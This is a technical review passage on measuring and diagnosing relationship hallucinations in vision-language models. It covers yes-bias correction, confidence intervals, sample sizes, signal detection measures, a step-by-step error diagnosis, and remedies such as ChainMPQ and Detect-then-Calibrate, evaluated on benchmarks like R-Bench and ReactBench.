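LLaVA-1.5's counterfactual score of 36.36% is probably 4 out of 11, since the next possibility, 8 out of 22, needs more items than a set of about 20 contains. Its total score of 21.05% is 4 out of 19, which leaves eight illusion items. The same sizes fit InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2. Qwen-VL's scores fit only if it had a twelfth counterfactual item, which the paper does not explain. The benchmark's code repository, *R-Bench* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), lists an annotation file called "web_data" that should show the actual item counts.

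Wu and colleagues drew two broad conclusions from these scores: that models ignore the picture in favour of common sense, and that they can't use context to reason about spatial relationships. A journal version of the study (Wu, Li and Ji, 2026) repeats the point about common sense.

### Allowing for yes bias

The right answer to every question in both tests was "no". A model would therefore score 0% by always saying "yes" and 100% by always saying "no", whatever the pictures show. A low score could come from a specific weakness or from a bias toward "yes", and a high score could come from a bias toward "no". For example, the models that *VaPR* trained on preferences between answers began to say "no" more often than "yes", which would have raised their scores on these tests.

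What we need is the rate at which each model says "no" to ordinary false relationships. R-Bench's main test provides it. Because "yes" and "no" questions are equally common there, accuracy is the average of recall and the correct-rejection rate. Rearranging gives:

correct-rejection rate = 2 × accuracy − recall

LLaVA-1.5 had an accuracy of 71.23% and a recall of 96.89%, so it correctly rejected about 46% of ordinary false relationships. (The published yes ratios imply that 50.5% of the answers were really "yes", but allowing for this changes the rates by less than a point.)

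If the items are independent, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, which gives the probability that a model with that rate would do at least as badly as it did on the small tests. For LLaVA-1.5, the probability of getting none of the eight illusion items right is (1 − 0.456)⁸, or about 0.008. The probability of getting four or fewer of the eleven counterfactual items right is about 0.38.

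| Model | Ordinary correct-rejection rate | Counterfactual score | Probability of that or worse | Illusion score | Probability of that or worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 4/11 | 0.38 | 0/8 | 0.008 |
| InstructBLIP | 42% | 1/11 | 0.022 | 2/8 | 0.27 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 55% | 3/11 | 0.057 | 0/8 | 0.0015 |
| Qwen-VL | 73% | 6/12 | 0.071 | 0/8 | 0.00003 |

LLaVA-1.5 rejected 36% of the false claims in the counterfactual test, compared with 46% on ordinary pictures. A gap of that size often happens by chance with eleven items.

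InstructBLIP's 0.022 looks stronger, but it needs correcting because the table contains eight comparisons, and the more comparisons a tester makes, the more likely one is to look unusual by luck. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest probability by eight, the next by seven and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies it to every comparison between models, so that testers can't correct only for the ones they choose to report. After correction, only the three scores of 0/8 stay below 0.05. LLaVA-1.5's is just below, at 0.046, and would rise above 0.05 if the test also counted unusually good scores.

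None of the four counterfactual scores is low enough to be convincing on its own, but each is below that model's ordinary rate. Together the models got 14 of 45 answers right, compared with about 25 expected from their ordinary rates. That would be strong evidence if the 45 answers were independent. But the models saw essentially the same pictures, so a few difficult ones could have lowered every score.

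The same problem affects the three illusion scores. All three come from the same eight pictures, and nobody controlled how hard those pictures were. Small, dark or cluttered pictures could have produced the same zeros without any illusion.

The calculation also assumes that a model's yes bias is the same on illusion pictures as on ordinary ones, which is doubtful. On R-Bench's questions with boxes, LLaVA-1.5 rejected only 11% of false relationships. A model with that rate would score 0/8 about 40% of the time. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 18 open models whether two photographs showed the same animal. Seventeen were biased towards "yes", and the bias grew as the pairs became harder. If hard illusion pictures have the same effect, some of the zeros come from a stronger yes bias.

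The remaining evidence shows only that three models from 2023 did worse on these eight pictures than on R-Bench's ordinary false relationships, not that the illusion was the reason.

### Intervals for small tests

A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a score. The usual formula is

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / number of items)

When the model gets all eight answers wrong, this formula gives 0% ± 0%, which wrongly implies that the model could never get one right. The Clopper-Pearson method avoids this problem by calculating the interval directly from the binomial distribution.

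| Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0/8 | 0% to 37% |
| 2/8 | 3% to 65% |
| 1/11 | 0.2% to 41% |
| 3/11 | 6% to 61% |
| 4/11 | 11% to 69% |
| 6/12 | 21% to 79% |

A model that scored 0/8 could reject more than a third of such claims in a larger test. InstructBLIP has the best illusion score, 25%, but its lead comes from two answers, and its interval almost entirely overlaps the others'.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests to check how often different intervals contain the true rate. With 100 items, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and even less often in smaller tests. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that initially treats all rates as equally likely, rather than Clopper-Pearson, because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For 0/8,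 the upper limit is 32% with the Wilson interval and 34% with the Bayesian one, so the choice between them matters much less than avoiding the usual formula.

The two small tests do not clearly differ from each other either. LLaVA-1.5 got four of its 19 items right, all of them counterfactual. If those four successes had fallen at random among the 19 items, all would have been counterfactual about 9% of the time. Qwen-VL's six successes were also all counterfactual, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. Only Qwen-VL's scores give much reason to think the illusion items were harder than the counterfactual ones.

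### How many items to collect

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model does worse on illusions than on counterfactual pictures, and the true rates are 50% and 70%. Two decisions set the size of the test. One is how often it may report a difference that doesn't exist, usually 5%. The other is how often it should detect a real one, usually 80%, which statisticians call its power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula, which for two separate sets of questions with one answer each becomes:

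items per kind = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. With p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.7, the required number is 7.84 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 90 items per kind. Telling 50% from 80% takes about 36 items per kind. Telling 50% from 60% takes about 385, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

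R-Bench's eight illusion items fall far short of this. Even compared with LLaVA-1.5's ordinary rate of 46%, only a score of zero would be low enough to fall below the 5% probability threshold. If the model's true rate on illusions were 20%, a serious weakness, it would score zero only 17% of the time, so the test would miss the weakness in five cases out of six.

If a model tends to get both versions of a scene right or both wrong, comparing the versions pair by pair is more precise for the same number of answers, because it removes some of the noise from easy and hard scenes. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two answers, about 46 pairs are enough to distinguish 50% from 70%. The same saving applies when two models answer the same questions, but not when a tester compares illusion pictures with unrelated counterfactual ones.

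Asking several questions about each picture has the opposite effect, because a model that misreads a picture may get all of them wrong. A standard correction, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey research, multiplies the number of questions needed by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (questions per picture − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between answers about the same picture. With six questions per picture and an invented ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, so the number of questions needed rises from 90 to 225. The correction can be larger. On a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the margin of error.

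Repeating the same question doesn't add an item either. It gives a more precise estimate of how the model answers that question, but no information about other pictures. In one of Miller's examples, question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial. A second answer to each question then cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The tester should average the answers to each question and treat each average as one result.

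### Separating sensitivity from bias

The correct-rejection rate shows how often a model rejects false claims, but not why. The rate could rise because the model has become better at reading images, or because it now says "no" more often to everything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by using both the hit rate (recall) and the false-alarm rate (1 minus the correct-rejection rate).

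The theory supposes that each question gives the model some amount of evidence for "yes", and that it says "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. True relationships usually give more evidence than false ones, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two ranges, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

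d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(97.5%) is 1.96. A d′ of zero means the model's answers don't distinguish true relationships from false ones. A negative c means the model is biased towards answering "yes".

LLaVA-1.5's hit rate on R-Bench was 96.9%, and its false-alarm rate was 54.4%. The z values of these rates are 1.86 and 0.11, so its d′ is 1.75 and its c is −0.99. The last column of the table gives the accuracy each model would have with the same sensitivity and no bias toward yes or no.

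| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) | Accuracy without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 71% | 1.75 | −0.99 | 81% |
| InstructBLIP | 69% | 1.61 | −1.00 | 79% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 74% | 1.53 | −0.63 | 78% |
| Qwen-VL | 79% | 1.66 | −0.21 | 80% |

By this measure, Qwen-VL's eight-point lead over LLaVA-1.5 disappears. LLaVA-1.5 was at least as good at telling true relationships from false ones, but it lost accuracy because it answered "yes" on weak evidence. A developer trying to improve it would do better to work on this bias toward "yes" first.

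*Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar case, in which models were asked whether a video had shown a moment of contact that some versions left out. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58% and Qwen2.5-72B scored 60%, and both had a d′ of 0.51. But Gemini leaned strongly towards "yes" (c = −0.70), while Qwen hardly leaned at all (c = +0.08).

These figures depend on the assumption that evidence for true and false relationships follows two bell curves of equal width, which a single pair of rates can't test. *Represented but misread* (2026) provides some support for using the theory with language models. It found that attempts to change the models' response bias mainly moved the criterion and left sensitivity roughly unchanged. It also found that the criterion depends on both the model and the prompt, so comparisons between kinds of hallucination should use the same prompt.

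R-Bench's counterfactual and illusion tests contain no true relationships, so they have no hit rate, and d′ and c can't be calculated. A tester can fix this by adding matched pictures in which the relationship is real, such as one of two men holding hands.

Those pictures should not be too easy. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 accepted 85 of 100 false contacts in aligned photographs and 97 of 100 real ones. Its d′ would be 0.84, about half the ordinary value, which would point to a loss of sensitivity. If it accepted 99.7% of the real contacts instead, its d′ would be 1.75, the same as on ordinary pictures, and bias alone would explain the 85 errors, so the diagnosis would depend on about three answers in a hundred. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem in a text-only memory test, where hit rates were all close to 100% and differences in d′ reflected only how often each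 model gave false alarms.

Scores of 0% and 100% also need a small correction, because z is infinite at both. Rayeed and colleagues use the usual one, which adds 0.5 to the answer count and 1 to the number of questions, so 8 out of 8 becomes 8.5 out of 9, or 94%.

A simpler check on bias is to subtract the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes" from the yes ratio. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* uses this difference together with paired accuracy, which, as in VI-Probe, counts a pair as correct only if both answers are right. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" more than 90% of the time on three benchmarks where about half the correct answers were "yes".

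### Giving credit only for six right answers

ContraSense extends paired accuracy to six questions about each picture. Lin and colleagues take the lowest of the six answers' scores as the picture's score, so a picture gets no credit if any answer is wrong.

This makes guessing almost useless, since with five options per question, random answers would get a picture right about once in 15,600 tries. But it also makes the scores much lower than accuracy on single questions. GPT-4.1 got 470 of 783 pictures right, or 60%. If errors on the six questions were independent and equally common, its accuracy per question would be the sixth root of 0.60, or about 92%. On the ordinary pictures, where it scored 86%, the same calculation gives 97.5%. The gap between the two sets would then be about 6 points per question, compared with 26 points per picture.

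Errors on one picture are unlikely to be independent, since a model that mistakes a tiger for a dog may also misjudge what is odd about it. The score alone is consistent with an average accuracy per question anywhere from 60%, if GPT-4.1 got all six questions wrong in each failed picture, to 93%, if it got only one wrong. The accuracies in the supplement can't narrow this range, because they come from hand-picked questions.

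The number of pictures also determines the margin of error. With 783 pictures, GPT-4.1's score is uncertain by about 3.4 points either way. Treating the 4,698 questions as if each had its own picture would give a margin of 1.4 points, which is much too small.

In a relationship test, all-or-nothing scoring is best limited to groups of questions about the same relationship. Otherwise, a model that gets the relationship right but an object's colour wrong would score zero.

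### What to state when reporting results

- The number of pictures and questions for each kind of hallucination, and how many of the right answers were "yes" and "no".
- Hits and false alarms as counts, with refusals and unreadable answers listed separately. Accuracy alone, which is all that Qin and colleagues give for R-Bench in their main table, can rise because a model says "yes" more often.
- The same counts for ordinary pictures of similar difficulty, using the same prompt.
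- A 95% interval for every rate, the method behind it, and whether it allows for several questions about one picture.
- How many comparisons the tester made, including those that showed nothing, and any correction for them.
- The exact wording of the prompt, the temperature, and the number of answers collected per question.
- Accuracy on the relationship question by itself, wherever the main score combines several questions.

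## Deciding which kind a wrong answer is

Counts and intervals describe how often a model goes wrong. To correct a particular error, such as a "yes" to "Is the woman drying her hair?", a tester also has to find its cause. The controls described earlier can help if the tester rules out the simplest explanations first.

### Six steps

1. Check the label. At least two people answer the question from the picture without knowing the model's answer. If they disagree with each other or agree with the model, drop the item. They also note whether the scene breaks common sense and whether the picture misled them at first glance.
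2. Check that the model recognises the objects. In a new conversation, ask what the woman is holding. If the model doesn't recognise the hair dryer, it has made an object error.
3. Run the blind test. A "yes" without the picture means that the question alone is enough to produce the wrong answer. Then restore the picture and ask the opposite question, "Is she holding the dryer without using it?" If the model says "yes" to that as well as to the original question, suspect a yes bias.
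4. Swap in a matched picture that differs only in the suspected cause. If the error disappears, that feature contributed to it.
5. Ask about depth or contact, such as whether the dryer is pointing at her hair.
6. Assign a kind, or record "undetermined".

The label check can remove many pictures. Zhou and colleagues had students compare ReactBench's edited pictures with the originals and the editing instructions. The students accepted about 40% of the edited pictures overall, and about 30% of those with altered attributes.

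For contact, Qin and colleagues used questions from the AMBER benchmark that ask whether there is "direct contact" between two objects "in this image". For an aligned photograph, it is safer to ask about contact "in the actual scene".

The depth or contact question also needs a separate conversation, because a model may invent details to support an answer it has already given. In *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, a model that had said a floating chair was on the floor went on to describe its legs as resting on the rug.

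An error is a co-occurrence hallucination if the picture is ordinary, the false claim matches a frequent pairing in captions, and removing the paired object eliminates the error. It is a counterfactual hallucination if people agree that the picture breaks common sense, and the model gives the usual answer but reads the same detail correctly when nothing suggests that answer. It is an illusion hallucination if the picture misled people at first glance and the error disappears when the misleading alignment is removed. All other errors are undetermined, including those for which the tester could not make a good matched picture.

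Here is the procedure applied to the three standard examples. The answers are invented.

| | Hair dryer | Motorcycle | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the woman drying her hair? | Does the motorcycle have two wheels? | Is the man holding the other man's hand? |
| People's answer | No, and the scene is ordinary | No, and the scene is odd | No, after a second look |
| Model's answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
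| Objects recognised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Without the picture | No | Yes | No |
| Matched picture | Brush instead of dryer: no | All but the wheel area covered: no | One man moved sideways: no |
| Depth or contact | Is the dryer pointing at her hair? No | How many wheels touch the ground? Two | Are the men equally far away? Yes |
| Kind | Co-occurrence | Counterfactual | Illusion |

The blind test gives "no" for both the hair dryer and the hands, so it can't separate them, but the later answers can. The model correctly answers that the dryer is pointing away from the woman's hair, but it wrongly places the two men at the same distance. The motorcycle is less clear because the model also gets the contact question wrong. Still, it answers correctly about the single wheel once the rest of the motorcycle is covered, so the "two" probably comes from expectation.

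A diagnosis based on one set of answers is unreliable. If each of the five model answers in a column is as expected 90% of the time, all five will be as expected only 59% of the time. The tester should ask each question several times, or use many similar pictures and report how often each pattern occurs.

### An error that fits two kinds

When a model says that the man standing behind a horse is riding it, the cause could be the frequent pairing of men and horses with riding, the misleading alignment of the man and the horse in the image, or both.

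The tester can vary the two causes separately. Moving the man sideways removes the alignment, and replacing the horse with a cow of the same size and pose removes the frequent pairing. In all four pictures, the man is standing on the ground.

| Horse, aligned | Horse, shifted | Cow, aligned | Cow, shifted | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | No | Illusion, since the alignment is enough by itself |
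| Yes | Yes | No | No | Co-occurrence, since the pairing is enough by itself |
| Yes | No | No | No | The error needs both |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Either is enough |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A yes bias, or trouble telling standing from riding |

The odds account shows how an error can need both causes. Suppose the prior odds of riding are 1:2 for a horse and 1:20 for a cow, and the aligned picture multiplies the odds by 6. The model then reaches 3:1 for the horse and wrongly says "yes", but reaches only 3:10 for the cow and says "no". If the shifted picture instead multiplies the odds by 1/10, both answers are "no". The error therefore depends on both the horse's higher prior odds and the aligned picture, so the tester should record both causes rather than choose one.

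No such swap works for the motorcycle, because the frequent pairing is also the one we would expect from common sense. It is therefore unclear whether counterfactual and co-occurrence errors arise differently inside the model.

### Testing two kinds with one remedy

If the two kinds arise differently, a remedy should help one more than the other. ReactBench, published in May 2026, comes closest to testing this, using pictures with objects erased or attributes altered. Zhou and colleagues chose pairs of objects from Visual Genome that occurred together at least 50 times, where one object appeared in at least 20% of the pictures containing the other. The attributes had to meet similar thresholds. This gave 1,595 pictures with erased objects and 639 with altered attributes.

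Each picture has twelve questions, one for each combination of three formats (yes/no, multiple choice and short answer) and four wordings. The examples below paraphrase questions about a hot dog whose mustard has been erased. The scores are averages over models.

| Wording | Example | Erased object | Altered attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Is there mustard on the hot dog? | 57.8% | 67.7% |
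| Usual fact first | Hot dogs often have mustard. Does this one? | 69.3% | 78.1% |
| False premise | What texture does the mustard have? | 55.6% | 51.1% |
| Absurd alternative | Is there mustard or a bicycle on the hot dog? | 31.6% | 22.5% |

Zhou and colleagues expected a reminder of the usual fact to mislead the models, but it raised accuracy, perhaps by hinting that something was unusual. The absurd alternative lowered accuracy the most. The right answer is "neither", so a model that says "mustard" may just be choosing the less absurd of two options, which makes such errors weak evidence about learned pairings.

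The researchers tested eleven models both with and without an instruction to examine the image carefully and reason step by step before answering. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Erased object | Altered attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −1.6 | +3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +4.2 | +8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −5.6 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | +0.2 | +7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | −8.4 | +7.3 |
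| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +2.3 | +6.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | −3.4 | +6.5 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | −3.5 | +5.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | −5.6 | −3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | +14.5 | +2.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +1.3 | −2.9 |

Reasoning helped nine of the eleven models with altered attributes and five with erased objects. The average change was +4.3 points for attributes and −0.5 for erased objects. Nine models did relatively better on attributes, and both exceptions were LLaVA models. If each model were equally likely to favour either task, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6.5% of the time. Models from the same family tend to behave alike, so these results provide less evidence than eleven independent tests would.

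Some of the published figures also need explaining, because the ratios between two models' error rates are more constant than separate tests should produce. Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's error rate on every erasure question is 0.83 to 0.84 times that of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With reasoning, it is 1.03 to 1.04 times as high. InternVL2.5-26B's rates are about 1.07 times InternVL3-8B's throughout. If the larger model of each pair is excluded, seven of the remaining nine models did relatively better on attributes, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

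The two tasks also overlap. A language model sorted the wrong answers about erased objects into three sub-causes.

| Sub-cause | What prompts the claim | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Part-whole completion | A visible object suggests its missing part, such as a skateboard's wheels | 26.9% |
| Activity-entity completion | An activity suggests a usual participant, such as a ball in a baseball player's glove | 33.2% |
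| Scene-object association | A setting suggests a usual object, such as a laptop in an office | 34.8% |

Wu and colleagues would probably call many of the missing parts counterfactual. If over a quarter of the "co-occurrence" errors are actually counterfactual, ReactBench may understate the difference between the two kinds of error.

The shares are rough because the language model received the written answers but not the pictures, and its instructions stated that co-occurrence had caused the errors. It could not attribute an error to a yes bias or a misread picture. ReactBench also asks about objects and attributes, and none of its tasks involves illusions. The difference in how models respond to reasoning is therefore a reason to test relationships the same way, but weak evidence that relationship errors have two mechanisms.

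### Is the picture read correctly before the model goes wrong?

*Debias in Text* attributes counterfactual errors to the language model's expectations and concludes that perception is not the bottleneck. ReactBench seems to suggest the opposite. In only 13% of its errors about altered attributes, the written reasoning mentioned the odd detail and then returned to the usual answer. In 50%, the model stated the usual fact without examining the picture closely, and in 33% it described the object but with its typical attribute.

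The 13% figure ranges from 4% for MiMO-VL-7B to 32% for Qwen3-VL-32B. The classified errors are only about 72% of the number implied by the accuracy scores, so the analysis probably covered only some of the pictures.

Another difficulty appears in one of the paper's examples, which asks whether a stainless steel sink is white ceramic or microscopic. The model writes that the surface is metallic and probably stainless steel, but gives "white ceramic" as its final answer. Zhou and colleagues count this as expectation overriding a correct perception. However, the question offered only two options, and the model may have picked the more reasonable one.

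The other 87% don't show that perception failed either, because a model's written reasoning can leave out details that its internal activations contain. *Debias in Text* provides better evidence because its text-only training left the image encoder unchanged. But the trained model still got about a third of CDH-Bench's multiple-choice exceptions wrong, and it chose the common-sense option in three quarters of those errors. The encoder may therefore not have supplied enough information in every case.

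Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, examined the internal activations of five open models. They used 469 pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked the models either what colour this strawberry is or what colour strawberries usually are. The models were right about the colour in the picture at least 86% of the time, but right about the usual colour only 18% to 56% of the time, because they tended to give the colour in the picture instead.

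The researchers then switched off selected attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of the input. Switching off 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads changed 68% to 96% of the correct answers about the usual colour to the colour shown in the picture, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. So for colours, these models answer from the picture by default, and a small set of heads supplies what they learned in training.

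This supports the view that perception is often good enough, but it does not explain why models make counterfactual errors. Lietzow and colleagues analysed only pictures on which a model had answered both questions correctly, and colour is much easier to see than whether two hands touch. The same method could test the three kinds of hallucination directly. If expectation causes the hair dryer and motorcycle errors, switching off these heads should correct many of them but have little effect on errors about the two men's hands.

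### Remedies aimed at relationships

Three methods are meant to reduce relationship errors without retraining the model. Their designers tested them on mixed collections of relationships, so the results give little evidence of which kind of error each method reduces.

In *Reefknot*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 21,880 questions about relationships in Visual Genome photographs and measured how confident models were in their wrong answers. Across three benchmarks, the two models they tested gave their wrong answers an average probability of between 62% and 80%. They contrast this with up to 95% for factual answers, though that figure does not come from the same questions.

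Their method, Detect-then-Calibrate, measures uncertainty by entropy:

E = −Σ p × log p

The sum is over the possible answers, and p is the probability of each. If E exceeds 0.9, the method recalculates the answer by comparing the model's last layer with the layer two before it. For a yes/no question, with base-2 logarithms, this happens when the more likely answer has a probability below about 68%.

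So the method will tend to miss confident errors. In the earlier odds table, the model gave "yes" to two wheels odds of 20:1, or about 95%, which is an entropy of only 0.28. If strong common-sense expectations produce errors like that, the method will miss them. It is better suited to cases where the model is nearly undecided between what it expects and what the picture shows.

The published formula is also puzzling. It favours the answer whose probability has grown most between the two layers:

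score = log [(1 + α) × p(last layer) / (α × p(earlier layer))]

The constant α affects every answer equally, so it can't change which one is chosen. Zheng and colleagues explain the method as using earlier layers, which are less prone to hallucinate, to correct the last one, but the formula can preserve the last layer's error. For example, if the earlier layer gives "no" a probability of 70% and the last layer wrongly gives "yes" 55%, the formula picks "yes". The released code is worth checking before reusing the method.

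| Hallucination rate, LLaVA-13B | Reefknot | MMRel | R-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 37.1% | 40.4% | 29.5% |
| Detect-then-Calibrate | 34.5% | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| VCD, a method designed for object errors | 38.3% | 42.0% | 22.1% |

Zheng and colleagues report an average reduction of 9.75 percentage points. The average calculated from the published rates is 9.6 points, and about two thirds of that comes from MMRel. The method did no better than VCD on R-Bench, whose false relationships are closest to a co-occurrence test. MMRel includes some counterintuitive scenes, but there are no separate scores for them.

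In May 2026, Qin and colleagues started from the observation that image tokens made up 88% of LLaVA-1.5's input but received only 4% to 16% of the attention in all but the first two layers. To find the image regions that matter for an action, they changed the verb in a question, such as from "hold" to "ride", and recorded which attention heads shifted their focus most. During the test, they increased attention to the regions those heads focused on, except for regions that the least responsive heads also focused on.

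LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on actions in MMRel's photographs rose from 71.1% to 78.1%. By calculation, correct "no" answers rose from 22% to 31% of all answers, so the model rejected more false relationships. All five models improved in this way. This fits a co-occurrence account in which the model gives too little weight to the right evidence in the picture, although Qin and colleagues did not compare frequent and rare false actions.

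The results on AMBER's contact questions are less encouraging for illusions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 58.4% to 71.8%, but correct "no" answers fell from 41% to 30% of the total. Four of the five models accepted more false contacts than before. These were ordinary photographs, and the models may have just become more likely to answer "yes". Still, attending more to the place where two hands seem to meet would not obviously help a model that has misjudged the distance between them.

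*ChainMPQ* breaks a relationship question into five smaller ones. For "Does the dog chase a disc?", the model first locates the dog and the disc. It then identifies what the dog is chasing, what is chasing the disc, and how the two are related. Each of these three answers, along with the image regions the model used to reach it, guides the next step. Finally, the model answers the original question.

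| Accuracy | Unaided | Plain step-by-step reasoning | ChainMPQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MMRel | 66.1% | 67.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, R-Bench | 79.9% | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MMRel | 71.4% | 72.1% | 75.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, R-Bench | 82.3% | 82.9% | 85.1% |

By calculation, Qwen2.5-VL's rate of wrong "yes" answers to R-Bench's questions about false relationships fell from 28% to 22%. Plain reasoning added at most 1.3 points in any row of the table, similar to its weak effect on ReactBench's erased objects. The order of questions may matter, since the model has to say what the dog is doing before it considers whether the dog is chasing something.

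The scores for LLaVA-1.5 are harder to trust. Its unaided R-Bench scores imply that "yes" was the right answer half the time, but its scores with ChainMPQ imply 56%. When the same model was tested on MMRel, removing the extra questions lowered the score by 3.7 points, and not carrying image regions forward lowered it by 3.1. The full method took 3.3 seconds per question instead of 0.9.

Chained questions could help with an image of a horse on a man's back, because "What is riding the man?" draws attention to the unusual direction of the relationship. They could also lead a model to describe the two men as holding hands before it reaches the final question. The published results do not show whether either happens, because they do not separate counterfactual scenes from ordinary ones and include no illusion test.

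### Remedies across the three kinds

| Remedy | Co-occurrence | Counterfactual | Illusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Helped 5 of 11 models with erased objects | Helped 9 of 11 with altered attributes | Helped 2 of 3 with photographs of illusions |
| Text-only training in *Debias in Text* | Not tested | +12.6 points on CDH-Bench multiple choice | No separate score |
| Detect-then-Calibrate | 7.5 points fewer errors on R-Bench | No separate score | Not tested |
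| More attention to action regions | About +1 point on R-Bench's image-level actions | No separate score | Not tested |
| ChainMPQ | +3 to +7 points on R-Bench | No separate score | Not tested |
| Editing the picture | Not tested | Not tested | Improved accuracy on classic drawings |

The text-only training may affect counterfactual and illusion errors differently. It raised average accuracy on three sets of exceptions from 66.8% to 80.4% but barely changed accuracy on HallusionBench. However, HallusionBench mixes illusions with errors caused by expectation, which the training should have reduced, and the paper gives only one overall score. MAPS, the similar method that trains on written exceptions, has no illusion results either.

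A fair comparison would test one remedy on one model across all three kinds of hallucination, using the same question format and pairing each item with a matched ordinary picture. If the odds account is right, a remedy that weakens expectations should reduce errors like the hair dryer and the motorcycle but increase the hand-holding error.
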